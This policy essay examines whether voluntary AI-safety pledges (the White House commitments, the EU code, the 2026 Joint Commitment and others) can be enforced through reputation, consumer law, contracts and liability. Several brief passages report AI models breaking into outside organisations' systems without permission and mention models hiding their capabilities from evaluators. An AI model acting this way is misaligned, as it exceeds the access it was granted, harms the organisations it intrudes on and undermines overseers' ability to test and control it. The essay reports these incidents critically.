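# Enforcing public commitments by AI companies to voluntary codes

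## What AI companies have signed, and what it means to be bound

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, have made public promises about how they will test and secure those systems and describe them to the public. No law required these promises, but governments asked for most of them, usually while legislators were still debating what a law should contain.

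A voluntary pledge is a public promise that no law required and that includes no penalty for breaking it. A code is a written set of measures that several companies can adopt. A government, a regulator, a group of experts or an industry body may write it. A signatory is a company that has publicly adopted a code or a pledge.

People disagree about what a company owes after signing. It may owe only an explanation to people who feel let down, and nothing they could legally claim. Or the signature may have legal weight because customers relied on it, a statute gives it legal effect, or a regulator treats it as evidence. The answer depends on the document and on where else the company has repeated the promise.

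### The documents

- The White House voluntary commitments, 2023. The Biden administration secured eight commitments from seven companies in July 2023, from eight more in September, and from Apple in July 2024. They came with no penalties, and nobody set up a way to monitor them, as Wang, Huang and colleagues found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).
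- Canada's voluntary code, September 2023. The Government of Canada (2023) wrote it for organisations that build or run general-purpose generative AI, and its list of signatories has 46 names, including Cohere, IBM, BlackBerry and Mastercard but not OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. It contains nothing on breach.
- The G7 code, October 2023. The governments of seven large democracies wrote the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a list of eleven actions that any organisation may endorse. It names no penalty, though the governments promised to work on monitoring tools.
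- The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul with sixteen companies, each of which promised to publish a safety framework: its own document setting out how it will test its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. There is no penalty for breaking the promise.
- The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, July 2025. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, and most of the large American developers signed, though Meta refused. Signing is one way for the maker of a general-purpose AI model (a model able to perform many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots) to show that it meets duties under the EU AI Act, and a regulator can fine companies that breach those duties.
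- The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed this four-point White House text, which President Trump called "morally binding" and for which nobody announced an enforcement mechanism, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.
- The Dumfries House Principles, December 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions of international affairs, published ten principles after King Charles had brought AI leaders together in Scotland. In its announcement, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the charity disclaims any aim "to prescribe a regulatory system", and there is no penalty.

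### Who has promised what

The verbs in these documents differ more than the titles suggest. Canada's code has the plainest wording: signatories "commit to adopting the identified measures", which means every measure that applies to them. The code separates developers, who build a system, from managers, who run one, and it separates widely available systems from the rest. Of its eighteen measures, sixteen apply to the developer of a widely available system and only five to the manager of a system that is not widely available. Third-party audits before release apply only to developers whose systems the public can use, so a bank that signed the code can run an assistant for its own staff without an outside audit and still comply. A count of how much of the code a signatory has carried out should therefore include only the measures that apply to it.

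The G7 code is mostly advice. It describes itself as "voluntary guidance", and nearly every action comes with "should" or "are encouraged to", often softened further by "where appropriate". A company that endorsed the code but never watermarked its images has ignored a recommendation, and it could add that watermarking applies only "where technically feasible". In a few places, however, organisations "commit", for example to devote attention to certain risks when testing their systems, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The drafters may not have meant anything by the change of verb, but an endorser could fairly be asked about those passages, since they are the nearest thing in the document to a promise. The governments also presented the whole list as a stopgap for organisations to follow while governments developed "more enduring and/or detailed"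 rules.

The Dumfries House Principles raise the more basic question of whether any company promised anything. Constantin's *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the charity worked out the text in confidential talks with participants after the September meeting. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) gives the headline wording of all ten principles. They describe AI as an engine of progress, and prudence at the frontier as common sense. AI must serve people and the environment. Power should not be unaccountable, and people must remain answerable for decisions "where stakes are ultimate". The principles are not limited to software and also cover AI that acts in the physical world. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and its benefits and burdens should be fairly shared. It can and should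 expand both fulfilling work and the benefits of education.

Most of these headlines describe no act that a company could fail to perform, so it is hard to see how anyone would breach "Prudence at the frontier is common sense". Thesis9 reports that they come with a set of practical implications, at least one of which would be easier to breach. It is that when AI plays a part in the most serious decisions in fields such as health, justice, education and security, the people affected should be able to appeal to a human. A company would plainly breach this if it sold a system for deciding hospital treatment that gave patients no such appeal.

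Reports conflict on whether the companies signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in counting Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, and adds that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* relays a report by AI Weekly that no firm formally signed and that royal sources spoke of "voluntary support" instead. The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the drafting, names participants from the companies but no signatories, and quotes George Osborne of OpenAI as saying "We welcome" the principles. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the initiative because "it looks beyond regulation", according to AsiaOne's *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation's account is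 the best evidence here, and on that account the companies are contributors. Helping to write the principles and then praising them tells the public something about a company, but it falls short of a promise to follow all ten.

### The White House text of 2023

The 2023 White House commitments are a better example because companies did sign them, the text is short, and Wang and colleagues have analyzed it clause by clause.

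The companies made eight commitments. They agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their systems to find faults (red-teaming), and to share what they learn about risks with governments and one another. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, research the risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer.

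Some of the clauses are firm, such as the one to "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", under which companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Anybody can read a program's rules and see whether they cover AI systems. The seventh commitment, "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", is harder to check because it doesn't say how much authority a team needs. A company that doubled the team's budget and then overruled it before every release could say that it had kept this clause. The text supplied no test for deciding whether a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions before scoring anyone. One of those questions is whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, and the scorers had to work out their own measurable criteria.

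The commitments covered different models depending on when a company signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made commitments about models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 listed as examples of that frontier. For the eight that joined in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), the White House changed the point of comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

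This matters a lot for a company that trails the leaders by a year. Under the July wording, if "current" means the time of each release, none of its models is ever covered. If "current" means July 2023, almost every large model it has released since then is covered. Under the September wording, its new flagship is always covered, but a smaller model sold alongside it is not. Two companies could therefore release equally powerful models on the same day and have different obligations, even though newspapers would describe both as having signed the White House commitments.

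The companies stated that they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The Trump administration later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but, as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody undid the commitments. It is less clear what would end them, and nobody has the job of deciding whether they have ended. California and the European Union have since passed laws that cover some of the same issues, such as the assessment of severe risks, but not others, such as research on cancer detection. A company subject to both laws might argue that regulation has arrived and the commitments have lapsed. A critic might reply that they have lapsed only where the laws overlap with them, or that the White House meant American federal regulation.

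The companies also did not agree to publish evidence of what they had done, except under the sixth commitment, on public reporting. A company may protect its model weights well and, for good security reasons, disclose nothing about how it does so. Outsiders then can't tell it from a company that has done nothing.

### Five ways a promise can bind

Suppose a signatory's bug bounty excludes its AI systems, contrary to the firm clause above. Who can complain, and what they can get, depends on where the company made the promise.

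A company that made the promise only in the pledge is bound in honour, which means it has staked only its reputation. Anybody can complain. A journalist can print the scheme's rules next to the pledge, a customer can leave, and an engineer can resign. They can get an answer from the company, and sometimes a change of course. Thesis9 argues that the Dumfries House Principles are valuable because they give campaigners, journalists and regulators "something concrete to point at". How much pressure the pledge puts on the company depends on whether anyone is watching and whether its customers care.

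Now suppose that the company's website tells customers that outsiders earn rewards for finding flaws in its AI. Consumer law forbids deception, which means a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. The company cannot defend a deceptive statement by arguing that it was free to say nothing. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, can bring a case, as can state attorneys general, and many states let consumers sue as well. They can obtain an order to stop misleading people and, in some cases, refunds or a civil penalty, which is money a company pays to the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. They will not usually be able to make the company provide the bug bounty, because it can avoid misleading people in future by deleting the sentence. A vaguer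 sentence, such as one about empowering safety teams, might never support a case, because a court may regard it as puffery, which is praise or aspiration too vague to count as a statement of fact or a firm promise.

The position changes if the company has included the bug bounty in its safety framework and does business where the law requires it to follow that framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Leaving AI systems out of the bounty would then violate the statute, even if no customer was misled. The state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, but users cannot sue under that provision.

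A regulator may also supervise the code itself. The main case is the European Union, where the AI Act imposes the legal duty and the code is an agreed way of meeting it. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the company, and the Commission can order changes and impose fines. Firms that build products on someone else's model have a formal right to complain to the AI Office. A member of the public can write in, but cannot make the regulator act.

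Finally, the promise may be part of a contract. A hospital group that buys access to a model could write the bug bounty into the purchase agreement. If the company breaks the term, the hospital group can claim damages or end the agreement. Courts occasionally order a company to do what it agreed to do. The hospital's patients may have more at stake, but they generally have no claim because they are not parties to the contract. The White House text would not ordinarily count as a contract, because the government gave nothing in exchange for the companies' promises.

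The same sentence can bind a company in several of these ways at once. A company that copies a clause from a voluntary pledge into its safety framework and then its sales agreements changes what it owes and to whom, even though the wording is identical.

### Ways of failing

A hypothetical developer called Tarn signs a code with ten elements, including outside testing before each release, a bug bounty that covers AI systems, and a public safety report within thirty days of each release.

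Tarn adopts the code in bad faith if it signs without intending to carry it out. For example, its executives might sign because a rival has, even though they have already cut the money for outside testing from next year's budget. Even if Tarn later carried out all ten elements under pressure from a large customer, it would still have signed in bad faith, because bad faith depends on its intention when it signed. This is hard to prove, because the evidence of Tarn's intention is in emails and budgets that outsiders will rarely read without a court order or a leak.

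Selective compliance is more ordinary. Tarn signs in good faith but finds outside testing slow and expensive, so it drops that element and carries out the other nine. If it publishes a note saying that it does not use outside testers, and why, customers know what they are getting, but if it stays silent and keeps the code's name on its website, they will reasonably assume it carries out all ten. Wang and colleagues count partial implementation and empty claims of participation among the standing weaknesses of voluntary measures. But they also give a reason to judge some companies less harshly. A well-intentioned company may depend on suppliers whose practices no voluntary code has changed, and some of the White House commitments suited some signatories badly. The one on securing model weights, for example, also applied to companies that mostly do not develop models.

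Tarn might instead do everything it promised, but late. Its safety report might come out five months after the model. A tally at the end of the year would show all ten elements in place, but the people the report was meant to help would have spent four of those months deciding whether to use the model without the report Tarn had promised them. A company can be accused of lateness only if it had a deadline. In 2023 the White House announced that the companies would undertake their commitments "immediately", which is clear enough for a bug bounty but not for a research programme. LaCasse reports that the task force behind the 2026 Joint Commitment has set dates at the end of December and January, but it is unknown what happens to a company that misses one.

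An honest disagreement about wording can look like a breach. Tarn's bug bounty pays for flaws in the software around its model, such as a hole that exposes other people's conversations, but not for a cleverly worded request that gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Tarn says, correctly, that its AI systems are in the scheme. A critic says that the model's own behaviour is the part that matters, and that a scheme without it is a sham. Both readings are reasonable, and the ten elements do not decide between them. It would be wrong to punish Tarn for taking the narrower one, at least until somebody with authority has told it which is right. It might not be wrong if Tarn's own staff had read the clause broadly when they signed and adopted the narrow reading only after the first awkward report came in.

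Tarn might also withdraw from the code in its second year. If it gives notice before its next release, customers can switch to another company. Withdrawing a week after a reporter discovers that it skipped the outside testing would not excuse that breach. Signatories of the 2023 White House text declared that they meant to continue until regulation arrived, so one that left earlier would be going back on its stated intention, whereas a code with no stated duration leaves Tarn freer to withdraw. Leaving the EU code would not release it from the AI Act, and abandoning a contract could make it liable for damages. It can withdraw from a bare pledge at any time, as long as it stops telling people that it has signed.

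## The case for leaving pledges voluntary

The Trump administration wants AI companies to make safety promises but does not want a new law punishing them for breaking those promises. Much of the industry likes this arrangement. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes venture capitalists and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week as "ebullient" about it.

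Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that nobody yet knows the best way to test or control the most capable models, so a rule written this year may require the wrong thing next year. Companies can agree a pledge in weeks and revise it just as fast. If the pledge leaves the method open, they can try different methods and copy whichever works. Supporters also expect a company that does badly to lose customers, and one that hurts somebody to end up in court. They conclude that a penalty for breaking the pledge would add little safety and would give companies a reason not to sign.

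### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX. Trump published the commitment as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the same day he told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the document has two pages, one of them for signatures.

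Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text. The signatories begin by declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They then commit to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls. Each company will "implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models", alignment being whether a model does what its developers intend. The controls apply during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
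2. An internal team. The company will "empower" a team to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside check. The company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses separately whether the controls work.
4. A board committee. An "independent committee of the board of directors" will receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and will make sure that problems get fixed.

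This is a sensible design. If engineers switch off a monitor to meet a launch date, the internal team should notice, and if the team keeps quiet, the outside auditor should notice. But the company picks the auditor, and the reports go only to its own board. None of the four points requires anyone to tell the public or the government what the auditor found.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Mascellino reports that they committed to them anyway.

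*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) points out that a company that ignores the Joint Commitment faces no stated consequence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump compared the commitment to "a constitution", which is odd because courts enforce constitutions. His phrase "morally binding" is more accurate, since the companies have only a moral obligation to comply.

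Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the document "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed a path towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The paper called the framework "in many ways a positive step" but warned that other questions about governing these systems remain open.

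Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, liked the independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society at Harvard, rejected the whole approach. Duball quotes him as saying the only way to reduce the risks is through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" between developers. Khanna's objection is easier to meet, because the companies could keep all four points and change only who reads the auditor's report.

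The Joint Commitment had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the task force of officials that follows up on it. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance. Stan reports these dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) and adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

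Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It does add some, because in January a journalist can ask each company for its auditor's name, which would have been pointless in October. But a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, then give the auditor nothing to inspect until the summer. Faisal (2026) also notes, in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are meant to watch.

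### Does the science move too fast for rules?

There is good evidence that AI rules age badly. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier report by a House AI task force.

Legislators have also had trouble deciding which models a rule should cover. Several have based the decision on the amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while an earlier American federal threshold was ten times higher. Computation is easy to measure, and developers know the figure in advance. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, explains that better algorithms let developers do more with less computation, and that cheap further training can change what a model can do without pushing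 it over the threshold. A threshold set in 2023 may therefore miss a dangerous model in 2026.

De Mooy still leaves room for government rules. She would use the number only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and would give the authorities power to update the criteria. If that can work, fast-moving science is a reason to write rules that officials can change rather than a reason to prefer pledges. Pledges also go out of date. The 2023 White House commitments still list GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the frontier, and nobody has the job of updating them.

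The argument is also stronger for the Joint Commitment's internal controls than for its auditor and board committee. Researchers disagree about how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do, and a statute that prescribed one test could leave companies running it long after researchers had stopped trusting it. Auditors and board committees, however, have been checking company accounts for decades. American law has required listed companies to have independent audit committees since the early 2000s, and this has not stopped accountants from changing their methods. A legislature could similarly require an outside audit of AI controls and leave the method mostly open.

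Trump gave a different reason for leaving the companies to police themselves. He told reporters that the models' complexity makes it "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. If he is right, the outside auditors he had just asked the companies to hire will struggle too. A government could hire similar people if those auditors can do the job.

The claim about experiments is more persuasive. Suppose one company uses a second AI model to watch everything its main model does, while another relies on cutting its test machines off from the internet. A year later they could compare how many incidents each had, but only if they shared their failures as well as their successes. They might do this at the signatories' regular meetings, and Faisal reports that the task force will communicate with the signatories through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Academics, customers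 and companies outside the six would learn only what the participants chose to publish.

### Speed

Companies can agree on pledges quickly. LaCasse reports that the Dumfries House Principles took about two months from the first meeting to publication. The six companies signed the Joint Commitment while Congress was at an impasse, about two months after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

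However, the first dates did not come until nine weeks after the signing, and there is still no date for a finished audit. Legislatures also aren't always far behind. In the same month as the signing, California became the first state to pass a law on audit standards, according to The News International.

Speed is most valuable when a pledge fills the gap before a law arrives, but the President who obtained this pledge opposes federal legislation. Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that the task force's first official meeting, in October, started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology but did not discuss new laws or rules. Because the pledge may last for years as a stopgap, it needs a better defence than how quickly it was agreed.

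Supporters of voluntary pledges also argue that enforcement discourages companies from promising anything. A company that signs a pledge with no penalty risks some embarrassment. If a regulator could fine it for every broken element, its lawyers would advise it to promise only what it already does, to replace "will" with "aims to", or not to sign. The companies most worried about safety might then promise less than they would have voluntarily, and the public would lose the promises that were hardest to keep. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) notes that the same six companies already face European fines of up to 3% of global turnover if they break the EU's rules. Their lawyers therefore have reason to read any new promise closely.

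### Reputation, when nobody can see the breach

The signatories say the purpose of their pledges is to earn trust. "Safety is how trust is earned," Huang said at the White House, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. A hospital or bank that stops trusting a developer can take its business elsewhere, which may cost the developer more than a fine would.

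This works only if the hospital finds out. If a signatory's auditor reports that the controls failed in a third of its tests, and the board committee reads the report and decides to launch anyway, the company has broken its promise to make sure problems get fixed. But its customers see a new model and a press release that mentions an independent audit. Unless somebody leaks the report or the model fails in a dramatic way, the company's reputation might even improve.

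Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI before the Joint Commitment existed. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported, based on company emails, that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Customers could not have punished OpenAI for this at the time, because they didn't know about it. Even afterwards, it is hard to see any punishment. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, so investors had hardly abandoned it. This doesn't prove that reputation counts for nothing, because OpenAI might have been worth more without the scandal.

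There is some evidence on the other side. Mascellino describes how Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and how Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. The companies may have valued a reputation for candour. They may also have expected the affected organisations to notice. Unlike an intrusion, a skipped audit usually has no victim who can complain.

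AI companies also partly share a reputation. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by The News International, three-quarters of Americans said that AI firms had not done enough to prevent major damage. People who think this about the whole industry may not notice which of the six has the better audit committee. A careful company then gets only some of the credit for its care and takes some of the blame for its rivals' carelessness.

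Anyone who relies on reputation to keep companies honest should therefore want the auditors' findings published, except for details that would help attackers. The companies could agree to this now, without a new law. For now, the government may learn more than customers do. The task force is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Its leaders have warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan, but they did not say how they would respond to such a failure.

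### Existing liability law

In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he thinks careless AI companies should be held accountable through product liability law, which makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product hurts someone, and that the government should not have to approve AI models.

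Safety advocates reply that such laws act only after the damage is done. Court cases do come afterward, but the prospect of liability can influence developers earlier. A developer that expects to pay for a break-in next year has a reason to secure its test machines this year, just as a carmaker that expects lawsuits has a reason to test its brakes.

Liability gives companies the weakest incentive to prevent the worst harms. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share offering that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, making them a hundred times larger gives its shareholders no further reason to avoid them. Liability may therefore work fairly well for leaked medical records but poorly for an engineered epidemic, which is closer to what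 the Joint Commitment is about.

The law is also unsettled. Duball reports that Anthropic told investors it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it was unclear which laws apply to harm by chatbots. This uncertainty may make a company more careful without making clear what it should be careful about. Europe is making claims easier with strict liability rules that start on 9 December 2026. Under these rules, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must still show that the product was defective and caused the injury.

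Even where liability works well, it applies to harm, not to broken promises. A signatory may have to pay if its model injures someone even though it carried out all four points faithfully, and it owes nothing for never hiring an auditor if no one is hurt. Sacks could accept this, since he cares about the harm and might regard the pledge as secondary. Signing can still matter in court. If the injured person has to prove carelessness, their lawyer can show a jury the four points and ask why the company skipped one of them. American courts often allow this kind of evidence, although it doesn't decide the case.

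Sacks also told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. A company that thinks its own product is dangerous can do this, but its rivals don't have to follow, which is what Pascal means by race dynamics. If Anthropic delays a model for three months to finish an audit, it needs some assurance that OpenAI and Google are not skipping theirs. A pledge provides very little assurance if its audits stay private and companies can break it without consequence.

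### The framework nobody outside can read

In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models before release. Developers would give the government access for up to thirty days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that officials would get no power to approve or block a launch, and De Mooy quotes the order as disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

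In late July it was still uncertain how the review would work, which models it would cover and "whether it is truly voluntary after all" (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The White House invited companies to review the framework at the start of August and finalised it that month. It was still withholding the text from the public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

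The argument for some secrecy is respectable, because a published list of the government's hacking tests would help developers train their models to pass them and would show hostile states what American officials worry about. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. But she points out that export-control officials have long kept their methods secret while publishing the thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could tell whether a rule applied to them. She wants the government to do the same here and explain which capabilities trigger a review, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn.

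Without those answers, outsiders can judge very little. Suppose a developer announces that its new model has completed the government's thirty-day review. A customer can check the release date but not when officials first got access, so the customer can't tell whether they had the model for thirty days or three. The officials may have found nothing, or they may have found a serious flaw and the company released the model anyway, as a voluntary scheme allows. A company that never mentions a review may have refused one, or its model may have fallen outside the scheme.

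The government knows which of these is true, but it now discloses less. De Mooy writes that days after the order, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If the White House wants to show that voluntary pledges work, it is poorly placed to be the only judge of whether companies keep them.

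The arrangement also may not be fully voluntary. While officials were working on the framework, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. If so, their cooperation is weak evidence that companies keep promises they are free to break. Under this arrangement, a developer can also face serious consequences without a published rule, a deadline or a way to appeal, so a company might reasonably prefer a statute that sets a fine.

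Outsiders could still ask each developer to publish when it handed over the model for review, whether officials asked for changes, and whether it made them. Some of that may be classified. Until companies publish the rest, the public can hold them only to what they have chosen to say about taking part.

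## Treating a broken pledge as deception

Consumer law doesn't require AI companies to sign pledges, but a company that signs one publicly is telling people how it behaves, and it may be misleading them if it breaks the pledge. People who want to treat a broken pledge as deception would leave signing voluntary and apply the law when a company's conduct differs from what it tells the public.

When the White House announced its AI commitments in July 2023, press reports stressed that they were voluntary, and advocacy groups and some members of Congress wanted enforceable guardrails. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a US law firm's blog post, soon replied that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce the commitments with its ordinary power over false or misleading statements to consumers. Senior people from seven companies had affirmed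 the commitments at the White House, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had then repeated or explained them on their own websites. Kelley Drye saw little difference between these statements and promises in privacy policies, which the FTC has policed for years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) gave clients a similar warning.

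Kelley Drye conceded that the text has "wiggle room" in words like "developing" and "prioritizing", that some of the commitments describe things the companies already did, and that the companies agreed only to what they wanted to agree to. The firm claimed that the FTC can still enforce the pledges "for what they are". How useful that enforcement would be depends on the legal test and on the clause in question.

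### The American test, applied to two clauses

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement and restated it in guidance on advertising (FTC, 2016). A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

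Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer, sells a chatbot to the public and says on its website that it follows the White House commitments, then releases a much more powerful model without publishing a report on it. The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is fairly firm. Signatories "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", and these should include the safety evaluations and the model's significant limitations.

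The FTC would start with the representation. Kelley Drye thinks that a promise in a public forum is enough, so the White House ceremony might count. Tarn's website is better evidence, because Tarn chose to tell its customers there that "we follow the White House commitments". The FTC also looks at the "net impression", the overall message that an ordinary person takes away, including what the company only implied. Tarn might object that the commitments cover only models more powerful than the industry frontier and that its new model falls just short. But a statement can be literally true and still mislead, and few customers who read that sentence would guess that the commitments left out the model they were about to buy.

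Next, the FTC would have to show that the sentence was likely to mislead reasonable people. It would not have to find a customer whom Tarn had fooled, or prove that Tarn meant to fool anyone. Showing that the sentence was misleading could still be difficult, because hardly anybody has read the commitments. A customer who hasn't read them is told only that Tarn takes safety seriously, which is close to puffery. The case becomes much easier if Tarn spelled the promise out, for example by writing "we publish a safety report on every major model". If Tarn aimed the page at a particular group, such as school administrators, the FTC would ask what a reasonable member of that group would have understood.

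Materiality is probably the hardest part to prove. The FTC usually presumes that an express claim is material, especially when it concerns health or safety, because companies rarely advertise things their customers don't care about. Tarn could try to rebut the presumption with records showing that almost nobody opens its reports. The FTC could answer with Tarn's own market research, or with emails in which the sales team used the pledge to win customers. Still, someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework may not care whether the developer published its tests for biological weapons. The people with the most at stake in those tests may never use the chatbot, so Tarn's statement may not influence anything they buy.

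The seventh commitment is to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems". If Tarn spends one per cent of its research budget on this, the FTC has almost no basis for a deception claim, because the commitment doesn't specify an amount. Tarn could say that one per cent is twice what it spent last year. The FTC would have a stronger case if Tarn had closed its only team working on societal risks and kept the sentence on its website, because "prioritize" is vague but can't mean doing no such research.

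Pledges are also mostly in the future tense, and breaking a promise doesn't by itself make it a lie. A broken pledge can still be deceptive in two ways. If Tarn never intended to publish reports, it deceived people about its intentions when it signed. The FTC, unlike a journalist, can demand the internal emails and budgets that would prove this. If Tarn meant the pledge at first but stopped publishing and left the sentence up, customers will read it as a description of what Tarn does now, and that description is false.

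Tarn could avoid the second problem by posting a clear note that it no longer publishes the reports. A company that admits to complying selectively still breaks its pledge, but it doesn't deceive anyone who reads the admission before buying.

### False claims of membership

The nearest precedents come from privacy. Under the Safe Harbor programme, and from 2016 its replacement, Privacy Shield, American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they promised to protect it to a set standard. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC said in its guidance that a company claiming to take part had to live up to the claim.

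Arent Fox's *FTC and 3 Companies Settle Enforcement Charges Regarding False Privacy Shield Claims* counts 39 FTC actions under Safe Harbor. The FTC brought its first three actions under Privacy Shield against a maker of human resources software, a printing company and a firm that managed property leases for mobile networks. According to Alston & Bird, another law firm, all three had claimed in their privacy policies to participate, but none had finished the certification process. The FTC later settled with four more companies. Two of them, Global Data Vault and TDARX, had let their certifications lapse but kept claiming to be certified. An AI company might similarly leave a voluntary code but keep claiming to participate in it.

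So the FTC will pursue a false claim about a voluntary scheme, even when the company is small and the claim is one line in a document few people read. But these cases were easy because the FTC could look each company up in a public register. Whether an AI company signed is rarely in question, so the FTC would usually have to determine whether it did what it signed up to do.

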